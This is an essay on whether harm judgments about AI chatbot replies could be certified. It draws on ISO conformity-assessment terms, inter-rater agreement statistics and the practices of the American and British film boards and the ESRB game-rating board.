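# Film and game ratings and platform content moderation as precedents for certifying harm judgments about AI responses

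## What it would mean to certify a judgment of harm

A harm judgment is a decision about whether a piece of content is harmful enough to restrict, label or refuse. Film boards have made such decisions since the early twentieth century, game-rating bodies since the 1990s and social media companies since the 2000s. Each has had to define harm in writing and defend its decisions against people who disagree. Companies that build AI chatbots now face the same task with their chatbots' replies. It is not obvious that anyone can certify that a harm judgment is right in the way a laboratory can certify that a plug fits a socket, since a published specification gives the plug's dimensions and anyone with a gauge can check them.

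Standards bodies use "certify" in a fairly exact sense. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines certification as attestation by a third party, and attestation as issuing a statement that something has fulfilled specified requirements. The third party must be independent of the provider and have no interest in the thing as a user. A maker who vouches for its own product issues only a declaration, however careful its tests. A product, process, claim, set of data, person or organisation can be certified, and the requirements may be detailed or general. ISO/IEC also allow an inspector to rely on professional judgement where a requirement is general. Certification is therefore not limited to things that can be measured, but somebody must have stated the requirement.

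### Three things a certifier could attest

A certifier could attest that a verdict is right, for example that a post was a threat or that a film is unsuitable for a ten-year-old. Most people who complain about a decision would want this certificate, but it is the hardest to issue because the certifier needs a stated requirement to check the verdict against. If the requirement is the platform's own rulebook (the written policy that reviewers apply), the certificate means that the reviewer read the rulebook correctly, and a person who thinks the rulebook is wrong learns nothing from it. If the requirement is that the post does harm, someone must first define harm in terms that a person unfamiliar with the platform could apply.

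A more modest certificate would attest that reviewers apply the rulebook consistently. To test this, the certifier would give the same items to several reviewers and count how often they agree. A team could earn this certificate and still get many cases wrong.

The certifier could also attest that the organisation followed a sound process, without assessing its verdicts. It might check, for instance, that the organisation trained its reviewers, kept records, heard appeals and corrected the errors it found. Process certification is already routine in other industries. According to the International Accreditation Forum's *What is certification?* (2021), people most often associate certification with ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a factory manages quality in an orderly way, but it doesn't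 guarantee that every part the factory makes is free of faults.

In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certifiers keep a certificate valid through surveillance, which means repeating the assessment, and they can suspend or withdraw it if the holder stops meeting the requirements. Both provisions matter for online speech because it changes quickly, and especially for a platform that rewrites its rules every few months. Certifiers also need checking. Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. For harm judgments, this leads to a regress, because a certifier who re-examines a sample of verdicts is also making harm judgments, and someone would have to check how consistent those are.

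### Reliability, accuracy and validity

The three certificates require different kinds of evidence, which people who work with labelled data often fail to distinguish. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) argues that labelling is a form of measurement and that researchers should judge it as one. In the paper's account, a team first defines a concept, then builds an instrument to measure it, applies the instrument to each item, and finally scrutinizes the results. For harm, the instrument is the rulebook together with the people who apply it.

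Reliability is whether someone who repeats a measurement gets the same result. The usual check is inter-rater agreement, which is how often independent reviewers give an item the same label. Validity is whether the measurement is correct. A rulebook is valid if the items that violate it are the ones that do harm. Accuracy, as people who manage labelling projects use the word, is the share of a reviewer's labels that match a gold label, the label that the scorer treats as correct. Experts usually supply gold labels. Where experts are too expensive, teams often use the majority vote of ordinary annotators, which Harvey and colleagues call a "silver label". Meta's precision measure for its own enforcement is similar to accuracy, since it also uses a gold label as the standard.

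Gold labels often don't settle whether a response is harmful. *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) compared the gold labels that trust-and-safety experts, who typically write a company's rater guidelines, gave 350 chatbot conversations with labels from 104 members of the public. The public's majority verdict differed from the gold label about a third of the time. In one conversation, a user wishes the chatbot a happy Fourth of July and chats about setting off fireworks. The experts labelled it unsafe because it discussed regulated goods, although firework law in the United States varies by state. An annotator who answered "safe" would be marked inaccurate, even though she may not have misjudged the harm. Wang and colleagues propose treating such gaps as differences in expertise, since the experts know the institution's policy and the public know from their own lives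 what is hurtful. On that reading, a high accuracy score is good evidence that reviewers follow the policy but rather weak evidence about harm.

Agreement among reviewers is even weaker evidence that they judge harm well. Suppose a platform bans every post that contains the word "bomb". Ten reviewers would apply that rule identically, and if the gold labels came from the same rule, all ten would also score 100% for accuracy. Yet they would take down an advertisement for bath bombs and leave up a message from a man telling his ex-wife that he knows where she parks at night.

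Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles sorted television programmes into categories of violence, aiming for high agreement among coders. They achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of domestic mishaps, in the same category as the action crime series *Walker Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell this story in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, citing a 1999 article by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein, but give no agreement figure. The result is probably because coders agree more easily about what they can see on the screen, such as a man falling off a ladder, than about the menace or intent that makes violence disturbing to watch.

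One developer of AI safety benchmarks (standard test sets for AI systems), interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), called reliability "a necessary but not sufficient condition for validity". This is the textbook position, and it holds wherever an item has one correct label, because two reviewers who contradict each other cannot both be right. Other developers interviewed thought that low agreement reflects real differences of opinion about safety. One who worked on mental health reported that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to identify harm within their own field, and that his team held many training sessions and group discussions to get its expert annotators to a satisfactory level of agreement.

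Kraus and Kroll sort content on a scale taken from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein. At one end is manifest content, which anyone can observe directly, such as how many times a name occurs in a document. Latent pattern content, such as what an ambiguous photograph shows, can be defined well in guidelines but still produces some reasonable disagreement. At the other end, latent projective content requires people to draw on their own background and beliefs, as when they decide whether a remark is sexist. Disagreement about manifest content is error, but Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement about projective content is information, because such content has no single correct label.

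Harm judgments fall all along this scale. Whether a reply contains a working recipe for a nerve agent is close to a matter of fact, at least for a chemist. Whether a joke demeans an ethnic group is clearly a projective judgment. If that is right, a certifier could sensibly certify that a verdict on the recipe is correct, but for the joke could certify only that the verdict followed the rulebook, or what share of some population would agree with it.

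### Rules and standards

Much of the trade-off between reliability and validity depends on the wording of the rulebook. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) uses a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, in which a determinate legal result follows from a triggering fact. A law requiring drivers to keep to a reasonable speed would be a standard, because an officer would have to weigh the weather, the traffic and the road before deciding whether a driver had broken it. Two officers with working radar guns will nearly always agree on whether a driver exceeded 65, but they will agree less often on whether the speed was reasonable. However, 65 is far too fast on ice, so the rule consistently gives the wrong answer there.

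Content rulebooks contain both rules, such as "more than one use of this word", and standards, such as "excessive bad language". Replacing standards with rules usually makes reviewers agree more, but it risks the same result the UCLA coders got. For subjective tasks, Kraus and Kroll advise researchers to rely on annotators' ordinary understanding of the concepts, because they think no written scheme can define such concepts exhaustively without losing touch with how people use them. This seems sound for a researcher who wants to learn what a population thinks. It is less helpful to a ratings board, which has to give similar films similar ratings and explain its decisions to distributors.

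A policy's author also cannot always clear up a vague standard by drafting more carefully. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy against "offensive language" that leaves open whether a person may quote such language for teaching. The author can add a sentence allowing or forbidding this, and reviewers will then agree more. But choosing between the two depends on values, and testing reviewers for consistency will not show which is better.

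### Measuring agreement when harm is rare

Raw agreement, the percentage of items on which two reviewers give the same label, is the obvious statistic for a certificate of consistency, but it misleads badly when harmful items are rare. If two reviewers judge the same 1,000 posts and each flags 50 as harmful, with 25 posts flagged by both, their raw agreement is 95%, even though each flagged only half of the posts the other flagged.

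| | Reviewer B flags | Reviewer B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer A flags** | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| **Reviewer A passes** | 25 | 925 | 950 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The reviewers agree on 25 + 925 = 950 posts, or 95%, which sounds excellent. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects this figure for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

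Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if each reviewer handed out the same number of flags at random. Each reviewer flags 5% of posts. By chance, both would flag the same post with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Adding the two gives p_e = 0.905. So:

κ = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.045 / 0.095 ≈ 0.47

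A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement here, so the reviewers' 95% captures 4.5 of the 9.5 points available beyond chance. Raw agreement is high because most posts are harmless and both reviewers leave most of them unflagged. Neither reviewer flagged 925 of the 950 posts they agreed on. They agreed on only a third of the 75 posts that at least one of them thought harmful.

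Kraus and Kroll found the same effect when they compared two automatic filters that a technology company was considering for a chatbot feature. On 7,795 user questions, the filters agreed 87% of the time, but kappa was 0.09. One filter flagged 1,052 questions and the other flagged 87.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) criticize kappa in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*. They had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials. On one feature, where nearly every trial fell into the same category, observed agreement was 84% but kappa was 0.04. They regard this as a paradox that makes good raters look incompetent, and they recommend Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gave 0.88 on the same data. Applying both formulas to some simple cases shows why the choice of statistic matters for harm judgments. In every row, the reviewers agree on 950 of 1,000 posts.

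| Case | Chance agreement in kappa | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each flags 50, with 25 in common | 90.5% | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| One flags 50, the other flags nothing | 95% | 0 | 0.95 |
| Each flags 500, with 475 in common | 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

AC1 gives a reviewer who never flags anything a slightly better score than one who finds half of what a colleague finds. Content review is meant to find the rare category, so kappa, the stricter statistic, is closer to what a certifier should want, though AC1's scoring may be tolerable when the common category is the one of interest. No single threshold suits every kind of harm. Zec and colleagues treat values above 0.6 as high agreement and values below 0.4 as discordance, but the same pair of reviewers could fall in either range depending on how common the harm was in the sample. A certifier would do better to publish the full table of counts with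 the statistic, separately for each category of harm. When there are more than two reviewers and not all of them see every item, the usual choice is Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

### What labelling an AI response involves

When the content is an AI response, the developer writes a policy that defines harmful output, and an annotator, who may be a person or another language model, reads the user's prompt and labels the system's reply against that policy. Some datasets ask for a single verdict, safe or unsafe. In the one that Wang and colleagues studied, annotators judged the chatbot's last message in a conversation of up to five turns by answering yes, no or unsure to 16 questions, on matters from direct physical danger to the endorsement of brands. Oesterling and colleagues describe how developers then use such labels to train models, to supply the reward signal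 that steers a model during training, and to evaluate the finished system. A film board's mistake affects one film, but a systematic mistake in these labels can affect both a model's behaviour and the test meant to catch the mistake.

Annotators of AI responses often disagree, and Oesterling and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources. Sometimes annotators misunderstand the task, for example by labelling a vicious prompt when the instructions asked only about the polite refusal that followed it. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous, and sometimes annotators understand both the task and the policy but hold different views of what is harmful. Better training helps with misunderstandings and redrafting the policy helps with ambiguity, but a conflict of values calls for deliberation about whose view should count. A low kappa, which indicates poor agreement between annotators, doesn't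 distinguish between these sources. The usual remedy is a majority vote, which produces one label per response and discards the evidence of which problem the developer had.

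## Film boards and how they rate, 1912 to today

British film companies set up the British Board of Film Censors in 1912, when each local council was deciding which films to allow. In 1930 Hollywood adopted the Production Code, usually called the Hays Code after Will Hays, who ran the studios' trade association. It listed what a film could not show, and from 1934 the association's staff refused approval to films that broke it. The Code did not distinguish between children and adults, so studios had to cut any scene that was not fit for everyone.

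In 1968 the association dropped the Code and, together with the National Association of Theatre Owners, began rating films by age. Today's American ratings are G (all ages), PG (parental guidance suggested), PG-13 (a stronger warning about children under 13), R (under-17s must bring a parent or guardian) and NC-17 (no one aged 17 or under admitted). PG-13 dates from 1984, and NC-17 replaced X in 1990. No law backs these ratings, but cinemas enforce them, and a film rated R can lose much of its teenage audience.

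The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) can still cut a film or refuse it a certificate, but it too spends most of its time on age categories. It changed "Censors" in its name to "Classification" in 1984. The BBFC's *110 years of classifying content* (2023) dates the PG, 15 and 18 categories to 1982 and the 12A, which admits children under 12 with an adult, to 2002.

### A forecast of what parents think

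American film ratings come from the Classification and Rating Administration (CARA), a division of the studios' trade association, the Motion Picture Association. Under the association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020), CARA's raters choose the rating they believe "would best reflect the opinion of most American parents". CARA does not claim to know whether a film will harm a child. The association says it does not seek to prescribe values or to nudge parents towards new ones.

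A PG-13 is therefore a forecast that most American parents would give the film a PG-13 if they saw it. An outsider with enough money could test the forecast by showing the film to a random sample of parents and asking how they would rate it. A claim that the film harms children is much harder to test, because someone would have to find out what happened to the children rather than ask parents. The drawback of forecasting parents' opinions is that if most parents are wrong about what harms their children, CARA can forecast correctly and still be wrong about harm.

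Raters must be parents with a child between five and fifteen when they join. They can serve for up to seven years, but must leave once all their children have turned 21. They cannot have any other connection with the entertainment industry. Deseret News (2025) reports that the board has eight to thirteen raters, three of them senior.

At least one senior rater and several ordinary raters watch the finished film. Each fills in a preliminary ballot with the rating they would give. The senior rater leads a discussion, the group settles on a rating, and each rater completes a final ballot listing the content that justifies it. A simple majority decides, according to CARA's *Resources & FAQS*. As with chatbot labels, a majority vote doesn't show how far the voters disagreed, but CARA has a better reason to use one because it is trying to predict a majority opinion.

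Several people rate the same film on preliminary ballots before they discuss it, so the ballots are almost exactly the data a certifier would want for measuring inter-rater agreement. CARA could easily calculate Krippendorff's alpha from a year's ballots, but it keeps all ballots confidential, so nobody outside can tell how often its raters agree.

The chair or a senior rater also uses the ballots to write the descriptor, the short line that explains the rating, such as "for language and nudity". It mentions only the content that led to the rating. A film rated R for "sexual content" may also contain a fair amount of violence, if the violence alone would have led to a PG-13 at most.

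A distributor who dislikes the rating can edit the film and submit it again. The chair may space out the screenings so that raters don't become numb to the material. *Famously secretive, MPAA pulls back the curtain on ratings* (Los Angeles Times, 2018) reported that the makers of the animated comedy *Sausage Party* re-edited it after it received an NC-17. A company outside the association can also decline the rating and release the film unrated, though most cinemas prefer rated films. The association's own members can't release a film unrated.

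Once the distributor accepts the rating, CARA issues a numbered certificate. Every copy shown in the United States must match the copy the raters saw, and CARA can revoke the rating if the distributor breaks the rules. The rating symbols are registered certification marks, and the association protects them. In March 2026 it announced that Meta had agreed to reduce its references to PG-13 in describing Instagram accounts for teenagers. CARA's status as a third party in the ISO/IEC sense is doubtful, because the association's chairman appoints CARA's chair, with the agreement of the theatre owners' president, and CARA is funded by fees from the companies whose films it rates. In its defence, CARA says that neither the studios nor the cinemas take part in rating individual films.

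### The strong-language rule

Most of CARA's criteria are standards. According to its public guide, *Common Descriptor Elements*, violence in a PG-13 film generally "will not be both realistic and pervasive or extreme", and raters can disagree about what fits that description. CARA's criterion for swearing is much closer to a rule, and two people applying it to a transcript would nearly always reach the same result. One use of a "harsher sexually-derived" word as an expletive requires at least a PG-13. A second use, or a single use in a sexual sense, requires an R.

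However, the raters can give the film a PG-13 despite the count if two-thirds of them, in a special vote, believe that most American parents would accept it because of the context, because of how the characters use the words, or because the words are inconspicuous. Suppose nine raters watch a film in which a pilot mutters the word twice under the noise of a helicopter. The count makes it an R. An ordinary rating needs only five votes, but a PG-13 here needs six. CARA therefore tells parents in its guide that a PG-13 film will normally have no more than one F-word, though an occasional film has two or three. The descriptor "brief strong language" on a PG-13 film usually means a single use.

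This seems a good way to build a rulebook. Counting keeps ratings consistent in ordinary cases, raters can avoid a silly result in unusual ones, and the higher threshold keeps exceptions from becoming routine. Counting still takes some judgment, because raters have to decide which uses are sexual. Kelly McMahon, CARA's chair, told NBC Los Angeles that a compound word beginning with "mother" used to count as sexual, which meant an automatic R. Raters now treat it as an ordinary expletive and allow it once at PG-13.

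It is less clear whether the rule correctly predicts parents' opinions. For the Motion Picture Association's *American Parents' Views on Movie Ratings* (2026), the polling firm PSB Insights surveyed 1,502 parents of children aged 5 to 16 in November 2025. When PSB asked which ratings would suit a film containing the F-word, 43% accepted it at PG-13 and 94% at R. When it listed the word among many kinds of content and asked how appropriate each was at PG-13, only about 30% called it appropriate. Both results suggest that most parents would give an R to a film that CARA's rule allows to be PG-13. But neither question mentioned how often the characters used the word or why, and parents may well mind it more on a questionnaire than in a funny scene.

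### Appeals to the American board

Only a film's producer or distributor can appeal, and only for the next less restrictive rating. A parent who thinks a PG-13 film should have been rated R cannot appeal. The appeals board watches the film, hears up to 15 minutes of argument from each side and up to 10 minutes of reply, asks questions, and votes by secret ballot. A reversal takes two-thirds of the votes, and members may vote to overturn only if they find the rating "clearly erroneous", meaning clearly inconsistent with the standards for that rating.

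Neither side may mention the money at stake or the film's ratings abroad. They may compare the film with others that CARA has rated, but the chair warns members that each film is unique. Members must disregard the comparison if they haven't seen all of the other film, or if parents' values can reasonably be said to have changed since its release. Past ratings therefore bind the board much less than precedent binds a court.

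CARA reviews about 500 to 600 films a year and usually sees fewer than five appeals (CARA 2024). In March 2024, the appeals board upheld the R rating for *The 4:30 Movie*. In April 2023, CARA announced that the board had overturned the R for Wes Anderson's *Asteroid City*. In October 2022, a tied vote left the horror film *Infinity Pool* with its NC-17, although half of those voting had concluded that the rating was clearly wrong (CARA 2025).

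The longest run of figures comes from the MPAA, as the association was then known. Between 1968 and 2018 the board rated 29,791 films. Distributors appealed 428 of those ratings, or 1.4%, and won 165 times, which is 39% of appeals and 0.6% of all ratings. Neither of these last two percentages is an error rate, because the 0.6% counts every unappealed rating as correct, even when the distributor found it easier to trim a scene than to appeal, and the 39% covers only films whose distributors thought they had a case.

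More seriously, appeals can reveal only ratings that are too harsh, because a distributor has no reason to appeal one that is too mild. Yet parents report overly mild ratings most often. In the 2025 survey, 220 parents said they had seen a film in the past year with the wrong rating. Of these, 72% gave reasons why a rating was too soft and only 12% why one was too harsh. A certifier who relied on CARA's appeals record would learn almost nothing about the errors that bother its intended audience.

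### The British board

The BBFC also tries to follow public opinion, but it consults the public before writing its rules and publishes the results. It updates its guidelines every four to five years and publishes research on particular subjects, such as domestic abuse and strong language at 12A and 15. Its chief executive, president and vice-presidents meet monthly to discuss policy and difficult ratings, and the board has published the minutes since April 2016, according to BBFC's *Statutory Classifiers Minutes*. American distributors have no comparable record of how CARA's raters argued about a film.

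British ratings also carry legal force. Since the Video Recordings Act 1984, most films sold on tape or disc have needed a BBFC classification, and selling an 18-rated disc to a child is a crime. Local councils have the final say over films shown in cinemas, but they nearly always follow the board. Since 1994 the law on video has also required the BBFC to have special regard to harm that a work may cause to viewers or, through their behaviour, to society. The BBFC must therefore judge harm, which CARA avoids doing, and it can only partly check those judgments with surveys. Distributors can appeal video decisions to the Video Appeals Committee, whose members are independent of the board.

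In 2025 the BBFC classified 1,315 cinema films, the most in its history. It gave 45% of them a 15, 35% a 12A and 4% an 18. It also audits streaming services that rate their own films. It has used an AI tool to flag violence, nudity and language in HBO Max's catalogue, but its staff still decide every rating.

The BBFC received 224 complaints from the public about its ratings in 2024, a year in which it classified 1,256 cinema films. A quarter of those complaints, 56, concerned *Mary Poppins*, as Screen Daily reported. The board had rated the film U, suitable for all, on its release in the 1960s, and raised it to PG in 2024 because of a discriminatory word. The film was the same, but the board thought the public's view of the word had changed. The complaints suggest that some of the public disagreed.

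The two boards can rate the same film differently. In *The King's Speech* (2010), a speech therapist encourages the future George VI to swear as an exercise. The American board, CARA, counted the swear words and gave the film an R. The BBFC first gave it a 15, then lowered it to 12A because of the therapeutic context. CARA's raters could have reached a similar result through their two-thirds exception, so the ratings differed partly because of how each board used its discretion.

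### Testing the ratings against parents

In CARA's own survey in November 2025, 83% of parents agreed that its ratings are accurate, 36% of them strongly, and 85% said that the films they had seen in the past year were rated correctly. These results suggest that CARA predicts parents' judgments well, but parents' answers are much less favorable when the question is worded differently. Iowa State University's *Parents prefer media content ratings system in national study* describes an earlier study in which only 5 to 6% of parents called film, television or game ratings "always" accurate. Both results are believable, since a parent can think the ratings are decent overall but sometimes wrong.

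Neither question really tests the forecast, though. Parents who have seen "PG-13" on the poster already know CARA's rating when they judge it. They have also learned what PG-13 means by watching PG-13 films, and PSB asked them to draw on that experience in some of its questions ("Based on your experience with the PG-13 rating"). If CARA slowly became more lenient, parents' expectations might shift too, and the share who call the ratings accurate could stay high.

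PSB came closer to a proper test when it asked each parent to rate 16 imaginary films from short descriptions. The scale ran from 1 to 100, with 10 to 36 meaning PG and 37 to 63 meaning PG-13. Without violence, swearing or nudity, the average score was 33. A nude painting or sculpture raised it to 39, and a bare backside raised it to 46. Both scores are in the PG-13 range, but CARA's guide allows classical nudes and bare backsides in PG films.

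There is a similar gap over swearing. CARA's guide allows infrequent use of the S-word at PG, but only 24% of parents thought it appropriate at that rating. Yet in the rating exercise, parents' ratings for a film with a single use fell on the border between PG and PG-13. Parents are evidently more tolerant when they judge a whole film, even an imaginary one described in three sentences, than when they judge a word. Showing them real films without the ratings would be an even better test.

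For *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings* (2001), Walsh and Gentile recruited 55 adults, mostly parents and grandparents, and trained them for five hours on a scoring form called KidScore. Panels of at least five scored 276 films, 253 television programmes and 166 games released between 1997 and 1999. Each product received a green light (suitable), yellow light (caution) or red light (not recommended) for each of three age groups, based on its panel's average score.

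| Industry rating | Age group | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G films | 3–7 | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| PG films | 8–12 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| PG-13 films | 13–17 | 60% | 32% | 8% |
| TV-PG programmes | 8–12 | 23% | 39% | 38% |
| TV-14 programmes | 13–17 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| E ("everyone") games | 3–7 | 67% | 15% | 18% |
| E games | 8–12 | 87% | 9% | 4% |
| T ("teen") games | 13–17 | 43% | 39% | 18% |

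Walsh and Gentile reasoned that if the ratings were valid, every figure in the green column would be 100%, and they concluded that the systems needed a universal overhaul. That test is too strict for some ratings. A PG tells parents that some material may not suit their children, so a panel that gives a PG film a yellow light largely agrees with the rating. If only red lights count as disagreement, the film board did fairly well, with 8% red lights at both PG and PG-13. The G rating deserves the stricter test because it promises that nothing in the film would offend parents of younger children. Half of the G films did not get a green light, and violence largely explained which ones did not. Television ratings did badly by either test, because panels gave a red light for teenagers to half of the programmes that broadcasters had labelled TV-14.

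Forty-two of the 55 panelists were women, and 35 had studied child development or worked with children, so the panels were not a cross-section of American parents. Walsh and Gentile respond that 87% of parents in a random survey of 600 households agreed with KidScore's evaluations. But those parents were evaluating existing KidScore ratings, so the survey has the same weakness as CARA's question about accuracy. The raters' scores on the form correlated at 0.73, which suggests that they saw much the same things in a film, though some of that agreement probably came from the training.

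Douglas Gentile later drew a more radical conclusion from the Iowa State study. He argued that if parents don't agree on the age at which content becomes acceptable, all age-based ratings must be invalid. This is a strong argument against a board that claims to know the right age, but a weaker one against a forecast, because "most parents would say PG-13" can be true even when 45% of parents would say something else. That forecast is of little use to the 45%, though, and descriptors serve them better. A mother who cares about violence but doesn't mind swearing can learn more from "some strong language" than from the rating above it. Raters should also find it easier to agree on whether a film contains strong language than on who should hear it.

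Descriptors help only if raters apply them reliably. Walsh and Gentile cite an earlier study of American television that found about eight in ten programmes with violent or sexual behaviour lacked the "V" or "S" descriptor that the industry's guidelines called for.

### Whether PG-13 has drifted

Critics have long complained of "ratings creep", in which material that once earned a stricter rating gradually comes to earn a milder one. Movie Mom's *Does PG-13 Mean Anything Anymore?* cites a study by Romer, which found that gun violence in PG-13 films had tripled since 1985 and by 2012 exceeded that in R-rated films. Such a change would be a failure for a board that claimed to measure harm, unless watching gun violence had become less harmful.

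CARA says ratings should change as parents' sensitivities do, which is why it wants current parents as raters. For a forecaster, this is a fair reply only if parents actually became more relaxed about guns over those years. Counting shootings can't establish that; it would require asking comparable parents the same questions decade after decade. The 2025 survey covers only one point in time, and its results are ambiguous. About 63% of parents called gun violence inappropriate for a PG-13 film, but when PSB described an imaginary film with a single scene of it, the average rating was around the border between PG and PG-13. Without earlier answers to compare, I would be guessing at what this split means, and so would CARA.

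### Secrecy and the studios

The best-known attack on the American board is Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated*, from 2006 (SlashFilm, *More Than Half Of All MPAA-Rated Movies Have Been Rated R*). According to Movie Mom's *The MPAA Reveals Some Details of its Famously Secretive Rating System*, the film's main charges were that the board treated independent films differently from studio films, that its secret raters had no qualifications, and that the appeals system was absurd.

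CARA has a good answer to criticism of its raters' qualifications. The raters are supposed to resemble the audience for the ratings, and a panel of child psychologists might predict ordinary parents' opinions less well. CARA defends secrecy by arguing that anonymity protects raters from pressure by film companies and the public. That justifies withholding names, but not vote counts or anonymous ballots.

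The charge of favouring studios is harder to answer. Testing it would require comparing studio and independent films with similar content, and the ballots would help to show whether raters treated them differently. The appeals board's membership gives independents some reason for suspicion. Each studio in the association can send representatives, as can up to eight cinema companies, four independent film companies and four organisations outside the industry. Each company or organisation has one vote. But a quorum needs only nine members, including at least three from the studios' side and three from the cinemas', so the board can hear an appeal with no independent producer and nobody from outside the industry present.

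The association has become more open since the documentary. In 2018 it released its first full figures on ratings and appeals, and in 2025 it put the detailed guide to descriptors online. Deseret News quotes Scott Young, a ratings consultant who spent more than 30 years on the board, as calling the guide "the most information that they've ever given out". Parents and film-makers now have access to much more of the rulebook, but they still can't tell how consistently the raters apply it.

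## Games and apps rated by questionnaire, 1994 to today

A rater can watch a whole film in two hours. Many games take 50 hours or more to finish, and what appears on the screen depends on what the player does, so two raters could play the same game for a week and see different things. American game companies faced this problem in 1994, when their trade association set up the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) to stave off government regulation. The board decided to have publishers describe their own games. Publishers know best what is in their games, but a strict rating can reduce their sales, so much of the ESRB's procedure checks what they disclose.

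The ESRB rates games E (everyone), E10+ (10 and over), T (teenagers, 13 and over), M (mature, 17 and over) or AO (adults only). It also prints content descriptors, such as "Intense Violence" or "Use of Drugs", beside the age.

### How the ESRB rates a boxed game

For a game sold in shops, the publisher fills in a long questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other content. According to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*, the answers also cover context, what the game rewards and how much the player controls. The publisher then sends a video of typical play and the most extreme content. For *Part 6* of a history that the board invited him to write, Harris (2020) interviewed the staff who handle these submissions. One of them, Rocco Buffalino, said that the board doesn't want "a decapitation montage", because raters need to see what leads up to the violence to understand why it happens.

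Staff check the written answers against the video and pass both to at least three raters. In 2020 the board had two full-time raters and about five part-timers, and it kept their names secret even from publishers. Raters may not talk while they watch. Each writes a "pre-rating", then they discuss the game, and each writes a "post-rating". Bill Garrity, the head of ratings, told Harris that without the pre-rating, raters would be tempted to go along with their colleagues. The pre-ratings, like the American film board's preliminary ballots, could be used to measure inter-rater agreement, but Harris doesn't report how often they match.

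One rater then explains the group's choice to senior staff, who compare it with the ESRB's past ratings of similar games. If the raters propose an M for a Second World War shooting game with little blood, and the ESRB has given such games a T for 12 years, the raters have to explain what makes this one different. The staff can overrule the raters but rarely do. The film board tells its appeals members that every film is unique, whereas the ESRB treats its old ratings almost as precedents. This should make the ratings more consistent, but it can also spread an old mistake to every similar game.

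A publisher that dislikes its game's rating can change the game and resubmit it. As of 2011, the publisher could also appeal to a board that the ESRB described as made up of publishers, retailers and other professionals. The ESRB's description includes no appeal for a parent who finds a rating too mild.

After release, testers play some of the games to see whether the publisher disclosed everything. They usually play a boxed game for four or five hours. The board can fine a publisher up to $1 million for leaving something out. It needs a heavy penalty for boxed games because it can't easily change a rating printed on a box already in a shop.

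Four or five hours is at most a tenth of a 50-hour game. In *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance* (2006), Vance dismissed the idea of having raters play games all the way through. The board was rating over 1,000 games a year with at least three raters each, so at 50 hours a game, playing them all would take 150,000 hours a year, or about 75 people working full time. Her better argument was that raters could miss scenes unless they were expert players, while the publisher already knows where the worst scenes are. This is a good reason to rely on disclosure if publishers are honest and understand what the board wants to know.

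### Two games that the board had to rate again

In September 2004 the companies behind *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* submitted the game to the ESRB, which rated it M (Mature) with five descriptors, one of them "Strong Sexual Content". The disc also held nude images of female characters and the code for an interactive sex scene that players couldn't reach in normal play. The PC version came out on 7 June 2005, and two days later enthusiasts posted a program, nicknamed "Hot Coffee", that unlocked the scene. On 20 July the ESRB revoked the M rating, and the companies agreed not to contest an AO (Adults Only) rating.

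Most shops refused to sell the AO version. Take-Two, the publisher, put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law. The commission charged the companies with deceiving buyers by advertising the M rating without mentioning the hidden content. But it acknowledged in its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006) that the ESRB's published requirements did not then include disclosing content that was unplayable without modifying the code. The raters had judged what they were shown, so more raters or better agreement among them would not have helped. The ESRB now requires publishers to disclose locked content if it is pertinent to the rating.

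In the second, less clear-cut case, the ESRB raised the fantasy game *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion* from T to M on 3 May 2006. The PC version contained a locked image file that let players see topless women if they used an unauthorized tool, and the game showed blood and gore in more detail than the raters had originally considered. The board said the publisher, Bethesda, had not fully disclosed this content. In a statement in RPGFan's *Oblivion Re-Rated M for Mature By ESRB*, Bethesda replied that its submission was full and accurate and that it had hidden nothing.

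Both sides may have been sincere, at least about the gore. *Oblivion* already carried the descriptor "Blood and Gore", so the dispute was about how much gore the game contained. A publisher can truthfully report that a game has gore and still choose clips that give raters too mild an impression of it. Picking "the most extreme content" is a harm judgment, and the publisher makes it before the raters make theirs.

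The ESRB warned parents in a notice about *Oblivion* that players create and share their own modifications, which no rating service can take into account. Its rating therefore covers what the publisher puts on the disc, including the locked parts, but not what players add later.

### One set of answers, several ratings

Even this procedure was too slow for apps. In *Part 7* of his history, Harris (2020) reports that Vance asked her staff in 2010 to break their judgment into multiple-choice questions and have software work out a rating from the answers. Buffalino recalled that he and Garrity were convinced it would never work. After many revisions, the ESRB introduced the system in 2011 for download-only console games. Vance described its output by then as "pretty good" but not perfect.

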